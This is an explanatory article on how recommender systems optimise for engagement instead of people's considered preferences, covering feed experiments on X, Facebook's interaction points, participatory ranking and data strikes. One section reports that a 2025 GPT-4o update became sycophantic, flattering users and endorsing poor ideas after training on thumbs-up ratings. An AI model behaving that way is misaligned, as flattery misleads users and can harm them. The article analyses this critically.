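The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only one moment, when Twitter was changing quickly. Participants might also have misjudged how angry a tweet's author was. The researchers checked this by asking GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the tweets, and got broadly similar results.

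Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study suggesting that the mismatch persists. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with a person's values than if they matched them. This is weaker evidence about what people want, because a person may want to read views she disagrees with, whereas Milli and colleagues asked users about the tweets themselves.

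### Switching the algorithm on and off

Surveys taken minutes after reading can't show whether a feed has longer-term effects on people, so researchers have to assign feeds at random and wait. In 2023, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya of the Paris School of Economics and her colleagues ran such an experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States, who used either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They published the results in *Nature* in 2026, and Nature Asia summarises them.

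People assigned to the algorithmic feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and gave traditional news outlets less prominence. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had almost no effect on their opinions or on whom they followed. Neither change significantly affected political polarisation.

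The different effects of turning a ranking algorithm on and turning it off help explain an earlier null result. Milli and colleagues cite a large 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Andrew Guess and colleagues, which also replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones and found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. Those participants had already used ranked feeds for years. If the algorithm had influenced whom they followed, a chronological feed would keep showing them posts from those accounts, so turning the algorithm off would not fully undo its influence.

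None of these experiments confirms the stronger fear that engagement ranking makes people hate one another. In the Twitter audit, individual tweets made readers feel slightly worse about their opponents, but seven weeks of an engagement-ranked feed on X did not measurably change polarisation. These feeds might still have an effect over years, or by changing what everybody writes, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people among millions can't detect that.

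The shift in opinion on X isn't a loss of welfare in Kleinberg's sense either, since a user may be glad of her new views. But she came to read posts, and the operator's ranking changed her politics, even if neither of them intended it.

### Rankings that shape their own data

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop like the one that can keep a page at the top of search results. What people see affects how they behave, so the operator trains its system on reactions that its own ranking helped to produce.

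Lerman cites an experiment called MusicLab, in which visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown artists and download them. Some visitors saw the songs ranked by earlier downloads. The researchers ran several separate copies of this ranked version, each starting with the same songs and no downloads. A few songs became very popular in each copy, but which ones varied considerably. How much people liked a song when they couldn't see the downloads did not predict its success well. Songs that happened to get a few early downloads moved up the list, where more people found them.

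The MusicLab rankings were misleading even though they simply counted what people chose, without personalisation or engagement weights. An operator who looked at only one copy of the site would have seen that the top-ranked songs were also the most downloaded, and might have concluded that the ranking worked.

On social media, the feedback loop also includes the people who write the posts. Suppose the woman in the earlier example replies to the political insult. The model learns that she answers such posts and shows her more of them. The man who wrote the insult gets more replies than his holiday photos ever got, so he writes another. Milli and colleagues point out that this would make their estimates of the algorithm's effect too low. If Twitter's algorithm had already taught people to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too, and comparing the two feeds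 would miss that part of the effect.

Franklin and colleagues add that behaviour can create preferences as well as express them. A man who is offered thrillers every evening may come to love them. The system's prediction was then accurate partly because its recommendations changed his taste. One can't easily say whether it has served him well, since he might originally have preferred to spend those evenings learning Italian.

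There is little direct evidence of this outside laboratories, because operators keep the necessary data to themselves. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) uses public ratings of books on Amazon between 1998 and 2018 to calculate a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. The measure covers people whose ratings in a category, such as thrillers, go from unusually high to unusually low for them, and adds up the ratings they give in between. A high total is supposed to mean that a person had to work hard to show the system that their taste had changed.

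The barrier rose significantly over the twenty years. But only 50,626 of the about 15 million people in the data had enough ratings and a large enough change in taste to be included. Rystrøm also had no record of what Amazon recommended to them. Amazon's range of books, its customers and their rating habits all changed over the same period, so the trend is at most a reason to investigate further.

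### The case for watching behaviour

Operators still have good reasons to rely on behaviour. One is that, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, it yields orders of magnitude more data than satisfaction surveys, which have the same drawback as ratings.

Franklin and colleagues note that survey respondents may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence their answers. Viewing time is harder to exaggerate out of vanity, because claiming to like documentaries takes a second and watching one takes an hour. But behavior can still be faked, since a program can click thousands of times for almost nothing.

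But a flattering answer can still be true. A woman who says she wants more foreign news and then reads about celebrities may be trying to impress the researcher, or she may be describing the person she hopes to become. Ekstrand and Willemsen would want the system to help her become that person. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. For them, the celebrity gossip may be the real preference and the foreign news a pose. The two-selves model assumes that the reflective self's preferences should prevail.

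Operators can also point to experience. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies have largely abandoned systems that use people's stated ratings because these predict behaviour less well. This defence is circular, because it judges methods by how well they predict behaviour when the question is whether behaviour shows what people want. But it does explain why a company whose income depends on clicks and viewing time would make the change.

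Doing without a ranking algorithm has drawbacks too. Lazar and colleagues note that a chronological feed becomes unmanageable as a person follows more accounts, and that it buries important posts from friends in other time zones. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. An operator can also combine engagement data with surveys. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of surveys to check whether people are more or less satisfied after longer visits. If they are less satisfied, the operator has reason to rely less on engagement, even though it has far too few survey answers to rank every post by them.

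### Thumbs-up for flattery

Chatbots can fail in the same way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. It praised poor ideas and endorsed people's doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). After a chatbot's initial training, software scores its answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring kind. The score combines several reward signals, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts, much as X sets the weights for its feed. For this update it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to the more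 agreeable answer. This change and others had each looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

A thumbs-up is a deliberate rating, unlike a click or a pause, but collecting ratings instead of clicks is not enough if people give them right away. A man who has just read that his business plan is brilliant may sincerely approve of the answer and regret it only after he has spent his savings.

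OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as its training data. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

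## What did the early work on aligning recommenders propose, and has it worked?

Ekstrand and Willemsen objected in 2016 to judging recommenders by behaviour alone. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that more people should make a career of fixing the problem. They wrote for effective altruists, who compare causes by how much good an extra person or dollar would do.

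Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon called a recommender better aligned if it served people's considered preferences, took less effort to supervise, or kept people away from seriously harmful material. In one of their examples, a user could tell the system that she wanted to get fit or see more of her friends, and it would slightly adjust what it showed her. In another, she would get a monthly summary of the time she spent on politics, sport and entertainment, and could set the mix she preferred.

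### Practice for a harder problem

Their main argument was that work on recommenders would help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. In both cases, designers need software that learns what people value from limited feedback, explains its choices and resists manipulation. Recommenders already have billions of users and face constant manipulation attempts by intelligence agencies and marketers, so researchers would soon find out which ideas worked.

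Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the direct benefit of better alignment. By their estimate, people spend 2.4 billion hours a day with recommenders, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better alignment made this time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% was a guess, and Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

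Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the essay gave hardly any evidence of harm. He thought that without a definite problem to solve, it was hard to know whether a change would do good or damage. He also thought people who mainly cared about AGI should work on AGI. In 2021 the authors added a note accepting that the evidence of specific harms was weak, though they stood by the main argument.

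One of them answered that some changes would be good in most circumstances, such as letting people tell a recommender in words what they want. Shah worried that people would use this to ask for proof that their political opponents were terrible, and get it. The Twitter audit later gave his worry some support, because following people's stated wishes hardly reduced attacks on their opponents.

The essay itself warned that an operator that can reduce anger can also increase it. A filter for angry posts might also bury justified anger, such as anger at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina.

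### How would anyone measure it?

An employee who worked on Netflix's recommender posted a more basic objection. Vendrov and Nixon had asked why recommenders weren't already aligned, and the employee didn't know what "aligned" meant. The employee argued that Netflix's system was already aligned in the sense that people surely preferred its suggestions to a random selection, and that without a measure of alignment, nobody could tell whether the system was improving.

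Another reader proposed a minimum standard, that people should be better off because the recommender exists. This reader had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the reader wanted. An operator could test the standard by switching recommendations off for some people at random and asking both groups how satisfied they were. But two recommenders could both pass even if one was far better.

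Another reader suggested asking people whether Netflix improved their lives, and checking whether the answers got worse as people let more episodes play automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues later recommended similar occasional surveys. A third reader wanted a small, representative group of citizens to deliberate about what the system should aim for. The operator would learn from them what to measure, but would still need a way to measure it.

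The Netflix employee pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it should be aligned with its customers as long as they spend their money on what they want. This leaves open what Netflix should conclude if following people's stated preferences made more of them cancel.

A subscription is probably better evidence than a click, because people have a month to think about it. But a household may keep paying for one series, or because nobody has got round to cancelling. Netflix also can't tell from a cancellation which recommendations were bad. The employee was right that no single number measures alignment, but an operator can still learn a lot from surveys and experiments that each measure part of it.

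### One problem at a time

Vendrov and Nixon also co-wrote *What are you optimizing for?*, though their employer had kept their names off earlier versions. In it, Stray and four co-authors looked at what large companies had already done to improve their recommenders, and found the same three steps in most cases.

The operator first identifies a problem, such as clickbait, and then finds a way to recognise examples automatically. Early attempts used simple signals, such as how long readers stayed on a page before returning to the list. Most large companies later paid people to label items as clickbait or not, and used the labels to train a classifier, software that sorts new items into the same categories. Finally, the operator adjusts the ranking, for instance by moving items classified as clickbait further down.

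This worked for clickbait, and the classifiers did better than the simple signals. Stray and colleagues object that the approach is reactive. Operators usually act once a problem is widespread, and each solution takes months or years. A solution can also cause the next problem, as when optimizing for time spent instead of clicks reduces clickbait but may increase addiction. Designers notice the problems that affect them and their friends, and define those problems according to their own moral views.

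Stray and colleagues suggested four directions for better work:

- **Measures.** Governments already survey people's well-being, and operators could adapt those surveys.
- **Participation.** The people a recommender affects could help to design it and decide how to balance their competing interests.
- **Interactive learning.** A system could learn what a person values by asking and showing her alternatives. The worst problems occur where people do little except scroll. They are milder in search and shopping, where people say what they are after.
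- **Deliberative judgment.** An operator could show people what they watched last month and ask how happy they are with it.

The last proposal might have caught ChatGPT's flattery, since a user who gave a thumbs-up when ChatGPT called his business plan brilliant might retract it if asked months later. But an operator can't ask everybody about everything, so it must predict most answers from a small sample. Shah had also warned that if the sample contains mainly people who disapprove of mindless fun, the system will take it away from everyone else.

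### Thirty values and nobody to rank them

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* addressed the same questions and had more than twenty authors, including employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. Stray and colleagues began with four existing lists of values and discussed them at a workshop with about 40 people. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 worked for civil society organisations, 8 for companies and 7 for universities. Nearly all were based in the United States, so Stray and colleagues added ideas from other traditions, including African philosophies that emphasise relationships. They then merged and edited the entries into a list of about thirty values, including privacy, mental health and awe.

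The article also describes how a company can put a value into practice. A team that wants more diverse news, for example, would define diversity for human raters, train a model on their judgments, change the ranking and test the new version on a small group of users. It would then set a "guardrail", a limit on how far later changes may reduce diversity. But somebody must first decide that diversity matters more than whatever it displaces. Stray and colleagues give no procedure for making that decision and list it as a major open problem.

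They also describe a common way to make up for scarce survey answers. The operator asks a small share of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and applies the model to everyone. This gives people's stated opinions some weight in every ranking, as long as the operator keeps checking the predictions against new answers. The same behaviour can also mean different things in different groups. Older people may read more slowly, so an operator that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how well it serves them.

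### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research on well-being when he announced that its News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), Facebook's work with outside researchers had found that passive use left people bored and envious while interacting with others made them feel better, and the company used panels of users to decide which interactions were meaningful.

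Facebook also had a business reason for the new measure. People were commenting, liking and sharing less in late 2017, and internal documents show that Facebook quickly devised the measure in response, as Metz reported for CNN. Some employees feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used leaked documents to describe the point system behind "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

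| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook gave an emoji reaction five times as many points as a like because it suggested that a post had made a greater emotional impression, Nieman Lab (2021) reported. An angry face earned as many points as a heart. Facebook multiplied these points by numbers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

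The change largely succeeded by Facebook's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse.

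Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts a text comment at 15 to 30 points, depending on its length. Even at 15 points a comment and 5 a share, the post would have earned 305,000 points before the multipliers. A video that people only liked would have needed 305,000 likes to match it.

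Political parties noticed the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These witnesses had their own reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its hostile messaging. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway. But Facebook's own data scientists, who had far better data than the parties, also concluded that the weight on reshares was giving angry voices more reach.

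Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, criticise most recommenders for treating each recommendation as if it affected only one user. Publishers and other creators also respond to what a ranking rewards. Facebook may have chosen its points sensibly for the posts people were writing in 2017, but publishers and political parties then began writing different posts.

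### The measure becomes the goal

Facebook's researchers proposed several remedies. One was to reduce "downstream MSI", a boost that raised a post in a person's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank high in someone's feed because it was likely to provoke strangers. In early tests, reducing the boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

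Zuckerberg was willing to test the researchers' proposal to extend it, but according to an internal memo, he said that Facebook wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for well-being, and was now using it to decide whether to make the feed less harmful. In their synthesis, Stray and colleagues warn that a measure can drift away from the value it stands for once people use it to make decisions, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

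Facebook did adjust the points. By September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, and in August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Users had helped define meaningful interaction and had reported that the result was worse, but they had no vote on the original points or the corrections.

### A food charity lets people set the weights

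412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, uses volunteers to deliver surplus food from shops and canteens to food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations. A ranking that favoured short drives would please volunteers but send more food to wealthier areas, where many donors are, while favouring poor areas would mean longer drives.

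In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let the people involved decide the balance. They recruited 23 staff members, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations, and 15 completed the whole process over a year. Each person first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the date of the last delivery. Software turned each person's answers into a model that scored any organisation as that person might.

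Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and later chose between those rules and the model learned from their answers. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model. One of the other five, an employee of a food pantry and shelter, preferred his own rules because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than individual cases. His rules matched only 76% of his choices in a new test, compared with 90% for the learned model, so an operator that judged the models by accuracy alone would have picked the one he rejected.

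For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. Under this rule, each voter gives *m* − 1 points to their first choice among *m* options, *m* − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last, and the option with the most points wins.

The participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly all of them, including donors, thought donors should have the least say because their involvement ends when the food leaves their premises.

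These shares can decide the outcome. Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a shelter in a poor area or a school club, and the members of each group agree on which should get it.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | Club | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
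| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Shelter | Club |

The shelter gets 2 × 46 + 2 × 24 + 1 × 11 = 151 points, the pantry 106 and the club 43. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter and the pantry would tie at 125.

When Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on the charity's past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without being less efficient. But the test used only old records, and the system only suggests twelve recipients, from which a staff member picks one. Participants also said that they trusted the result and thought it fair, though they may have been inclined to like it after spending a year helping to build it.

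Of the cases here, this one gave data contributors the most control. The participants knew that their answers would train a model and what it would be used for, and they could inspect the model and reject it. But the people who eat the food took no part. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them because, as Lee and colleagues explain, they knew little about how the deliveries worked and the charity didn't have their contact details.

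Settling eight factors for one charity also took four or five sessions with each participant. The models can then vote on any number of donations without further meetings, but Facebook would still have to choose a few dozen people to represent nearly three billion users.

### Learning what a like is worth

An operator with no time for workshops can try to estimate the weights from signals it already collects. Smitha Milli, who later led the Twitter audit, tried this with Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt in 2021. As Stray and colleagues explain, the three researchers started from Twitter's "see less often" button. People seldom press it, but those who do almost certainly didn't want the tweet. The researchers used these presses to estimate the value of more common actions, such as likes and shares. Their statistical model accounted for how the actions depend on one another, such as that a person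 has to see a tweet before sharing it.

As a simplified example, suppose people press the button on 1 in 1,000 of the tweets they don't want, whatever else they did with the tweet, and never on a tweet they do want. Say they press it on 1 in 10,000 of the tweets they liked and 2 in 10,000 of those they replied to. Dividing these rates by 1 in 1,000, we can estimate that they didn't want 10% of the tweets they liked and 20% of those they replied to. A reply would then be weaker evidence than a like that somebody wanted to see a tweet, although Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies 27 times the weight of likes.

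This is a better way to set weights than guessing, but it depends heavily on the assumption about the button. Many people don't know that such controls exist. If older users rarely find the button, the calculation will count them as wanting almost everything they see. The researchers chose which button to trust, so only users who press it influence the weights, and few of them can know that they are helping to decide what everybody's likes mean.

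### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which began at Twitter as Birdwatch, lets users write notes that correct or add context to a post. Other users rate how helpful each note is. If the system showed the notes with the best average rating, the side with more raters would decide which notes appeared.

Community Notes fits the ratings with the matrix factorisation formula described earlier, usually with a single factor, which in practice tends to track political leaning. It uses this factor to remove the part of a note's rating that politics can explain, rather than to match notes to people's tastes. It then ranks notes by the remaining term, *b*, which measures a note's appeal across the political divide. The penalty on *b* is larger than the penalty on the factors, so the software attributes ratings to politics whenever it can. A note's *b* has to reach about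 0.4 for the note to appear under the post.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes from 0 to 1. For simplicity, we set the overall average μ at 0.3, give the two groups factors of +1 and −1, and ignore the penalty and the differences between individual raters.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Plain average | Note's term *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
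| Note B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Note A has the higher average, but its ratings depend mostly on politics. Its predicted rating halfway between the groups is 0.6, which leaves 0.3 after subtracting μ. Note B gets 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, so users see Note B but not Note A. Adding 1,000 more left-leaning raters who shared the first group's views would hardly help Note A.

The raters know what their ratings are for, and X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can check the result. Raters therefore have real influence over which notes appear. But they didn't choose agreement as the test of a good note, and the notes that pass appear under posts that X has already ranked by engagement.

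Agreement is also an imperfect test of truth. If one side refuses to accept an accurate correction, the correction may never appear. In the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay, Shah raised the related objection that an operator who ranked everything by its power to bridge divides might stop showing political news, because it nearly always divides people. The public would then know less.

### Reordering feeds from the outside

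Researchers can now test a different ranking without a company's help, using a browser extension that rearranges a feed as it loads. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tried this on X with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and published the results in *Science* in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down in some volunteers' feeds and up in others'.

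People who saw fewer of the posts grew about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more grew about two points colder. This is a small change, but the earlier experiments with chronological feeds had found no significant effect on polarisation. A chronological feed still contains many hostile posts, so it makes sense that moving those posts would have a larger effect.

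However, the experiment lasted only ten days, and Stray and colleagues note in their synthesis that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender. The effect could fade or grow in that time. The experiment also changed what readers saw without changing what writers gained by being hostile. If X adopted such a ranking for everyone, politicians might write fewer attacks, or they might learn to write ones that the language model missed.

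Piccardi and colleagues chose what the feeds in their study should aim for. Their volunteers agreed to have their feeds rearranged, but didn't decide which posts should move. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray helped organise, invited outside teams to submit ranking algorithms for testing on Facebook, X and Reddit. That let more people propose what a feed should aim for, although the proposals still came from designers.

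### Whose idea of humility?

A more flexible tool might let each person decide which values her feed should favour, but it would have to recognise those values in posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, tested how well people and language models can do this. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and asked 1,079 people to judge which of 19 basic values each post expressed. Each rater judged 30 posts, and a typical post had six raters.

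The raters often disagreed. They all thought a post saying that not all disabilities are visible expressed concern for others and had nothing to do with tradition, but only some also saw it as a reminder to be humble about judging people. A standard language model agreed with the raters even less than they agreed with one another.

If a feed has a slider marked "humility" and the software goes by the majority's judgment, a person who turns up the slider will get many posts that don't seem humble to her. Epstein and colleagues therefore had each person label a few carefully chosen posts and adapted the model to those answers. The model's predictions then matched a person's own judgments better than other people's judgments did. The rank correlation was 66% higher, though the correlation it improved on was low.

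A personal model gives its user more control, because her own answers define terms like "humility". But if each user has her own definition, an auditor can't easily check whether a platform shows people as much humility as they asked for. The study tested only whether the model could label posts, not whether people were happier with feeds built on its labels.

### Settings that few people use

Vendrov and Nixon noted that Facebook users could already choose which friends came first in the News Feed, but that almost nobody did. The Netflix employee had observed much the same about customisation in general. According to Stray and colleagues, many people don't know about the controls, find them hard to use or see no point in them. The researchers suggest buttons that people would press for another reason. On LinkedIn, for example, people can press "Insightful" to compliment an author, which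 also gives the operator more specific information than a like.

Low use of these settings doesn't show that people are content, because people can't easily tell whether a setting is worth the trouble. A "show me less football" setting may also remove posts about a footballer's political protest, and its effect may last for an hour or permanently.

In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) propose that users and creators share in the design of recommender systems. At present, they write, designers come up with the ideas and users mostly evaluate them, often without noticing, because a company shows two versions to different people and compares their clicks. Users can judge only the versions others have built, on measures others have chosen. Ekstrand and colleagues found few examples of more ambitious participation in practice.

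Legislation has given users some control. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody knows what counts as a main parameter in a system with hundreds of interacting parts. European users can turn profiling off, but the law doesn't entitle them to have their angry replies count for less.

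## Can contributors change a ranking by changing their data?

People who dislike a ranking can change the data that the system learns from, as well as look for a setting, complain to the operator or wait for a court or legislature to act. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and others, whose earlier studies had shown how much search engines gain from Wikipedia, later examined how many people would need to change their data to have an effect, and how much of a burden this would be for them.

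### Data as labour

In 2018 Imanol Arrieta Ibarra and four co-authors argued that data is a product of people's labour, not "exhaust" they give off while using a service. If so, the companies that profit from it owe those people something. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed data unions that would bargain with technology companies for their members, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and others suggested that such unions could strike. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds on this work and also cites feminist scholars who compare producing data to housework, which people undervalue because they seldom see it.

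A strike by data contributors differs from a strike by workers. A music service still has years of its listeners' plays after they strike, whereas a bakers' strike leaves no bread the next morning. But listeners can also give the same plays to a second service without taking them from the first, which a baker can't do with a loaf. Economists call such goods nonrival.

### Withholding, redirecting and corrupting data

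Data leverage is the influence that people have over a company because its technology depends on their data. Vincent and colleagues describe three ways to use it, which they call data levers.

- **Data strikes.** People withhold or delete their data. They might block trackers, erase their history or stop rating things. Someone who relies on Amazon can go on shopping there but leave no reviews.
- **Conscious data contribution.** People give their data to a competitor they prefer, for example by switching to another search engine. In 2015 many dissatisfied Reddit users moved to the rival forums Voat and Snapzu, where their posts and votes became the rivals' data.
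- **Data poisoning.** People supply misleading data so that the system learns badly, although an operator that detects and deletes this data is no worse off than after a strike.

Contributing data to a competitor is the easiest option because people can keep using the old service, whereas strikers lose their personalised recommendations. Even so, 30% of respondents in one American survey said they had stopped or changed their use of a technology company's products in protest. But people who leave a service don't necessarily withhold their data. A study of people who had left the dating app Grindr found that only a minority of those who deleted the app had tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

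### Strikes and boycotts

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated what would happen if some MovieLens users withdrew their ratings. They distinguished boycotters, who delete their accounts and leave, from strikers, who delete their accounts but keep using the service as guests. The system has to recommend films to strikers without knowing anything about them.

The researchers used the release with a million ratings by 6,040 people and a later one with 20 million ratings by about 138,000. They hid a fifth of the ratings for testing, removed the strikers' ratings from the rest and trained a matrix factorisation model on what remained. They repeated this many times with different groups of strikers.

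To compare strikes with boycotts, the researchers needed a measure that also counted people who had left. They called it surfaced hits. Suppose a woman rated five films, her ratings are hidden from the system, and she gave three of the films at least 4 stars. The system ranks all five, and the researchers look at its top three. If two of those are films she rated highly, the system has surfaced two of her three hits. The researchers add up everyone's hits and divide by the number a perfect system would find. A boycotter's favourite films still count towards the perfect total, but the system gets no hits from her. A striker is shown films ranked by their average rating.

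With everyone's data, the system surfaced 77.4% of hits in the smaller dataset. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, while a strike by 30% cut it only to 76.7%. Most of the boycott's effect came from users leaving. Losing 30% of users would lower the figure to about 54.2% even if everyone else's recommendations stayed equally good, so the missing training data accounts for only about 0.3 points of the drop.

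The strike looks more effective when compared with what personalisation adds. Ranking films by their average rating, without personalisation, scored only 1.4 points lower on hits than the full system in the smaller dataset and 3.3 points lower in the larger one. Even a random order does quite well on this measure, because MovieLens users give high ratings to most of the films they rate.

| Strike by 30% of users | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
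|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, non-strikers | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the dataset of 138,000 users, 77% had to strike before non-strikers lost as much as they did from a 30% strike in the dataset of 6,040. The larger dataset has more people with similar tastes. If 30% of users withdraw their ratings from the smaller dataset, the system may lose most of its evidence about fans of silent comedies, while plenty of those fans would remain in the larger one after a 30% strike.

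Most of the damage in both datasets therefore fell on the strikers. They make up 30% of users and lose the whole benefit of personalisation, which accounts for roughly 30 of the 50 percentage points of damage in the smaller dataset and 30 of the 37 in the larger. A strike against a large service therefore mainly worsens the strikers' own recommendations. An operator may still care, because strikers remain its customers and may buy less if their recommendations are poor.

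Vincent and colleagues argue that the small differences in surfaced hits could be worth a lot of money. They cite figures from Netflix, which credits personalisation with $1 billion in revenue and two to four times as much engagement with recommended items. They also found that a strike by 37.5% of users in the smaller dataset reduced accuracy to that of a method introduced in 1999. But the full system, trained on everyone's ratings, scores only 1.4 points higher than one with no personalisation, and nobody has shown that losing half of that gain on MovieLens corresponds to losing half of Netflix's $1 billion in revenue.

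The researchers chose 30% as a realistic size for a strike because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. This seems optimistic, because the survey figures include people who avoided a brand of coffee once, while a strike needs 30% of one company's users to act at the same time for the same cause.

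### Whose data serves whom

A strike can also show which people depend on one another's data. Vincent and colleagues had half of a group strike, then compared the other half with everyone outside the group. The table gives the percentage change in surfaced hits for people who did not strike.

| Half of this group strikes | Other members of the group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% |
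| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | −0.38% | −0.30% |
| Under 18 | −0.27% | −0.03% |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% |
| Artists | +0.15% | −0.07% |

When half the women went on strike, the remaining women lost about four times as much accuracy as the men. For people under 18, the ratio was about nine. When half the men went on strike, men and women lost nearly the same amount.

The men's strike hurt women more than the women's own strike did, because men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings. But each rating by a woman was worth more to other women. For every 100,000 ratings withdrawn, the remaining women lost about 0.31% when women struck and 0.17% when men did. This comparison is rough because a strike's effect isn't exactly proportional to its size. It still suggests that men's ratings help predict what women will like but are a poor substitute for women's own.

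All these changes are smaller than 1%, so a person choosing a film wouldn't notice the differences, even though the ratios make them sound large. The artists' strike even improved recommendations for other artists. That may be noise, or artists' tastes may differ so much that one artist's ratings predict another's poorly.

The researchers suspected that a strike would hurt similar people most when the group's tastes were unusual. To test this, they measured how much the films each group had rated differed from those rated by users in general. This difference correlated moderately with the ratio (0.55), but a few groups, such as teenagers and horror fans, probably accounted for much of the correlation. When the researchers compared ranks instead, which limits the influence of extreme cases, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant.

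If women strike against a company that discriminates against them, worse recommendations may drive other women to a competitor and increase the pressure on the company. But a woman who lives far from any shops may need that company, and she might refuse to join a strike that mostly hurts women like her. The researchers also warn that an operator could run the same simulations to find which groups' data it needs least and ignore those groups' demands.

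### Giving data to a competitor

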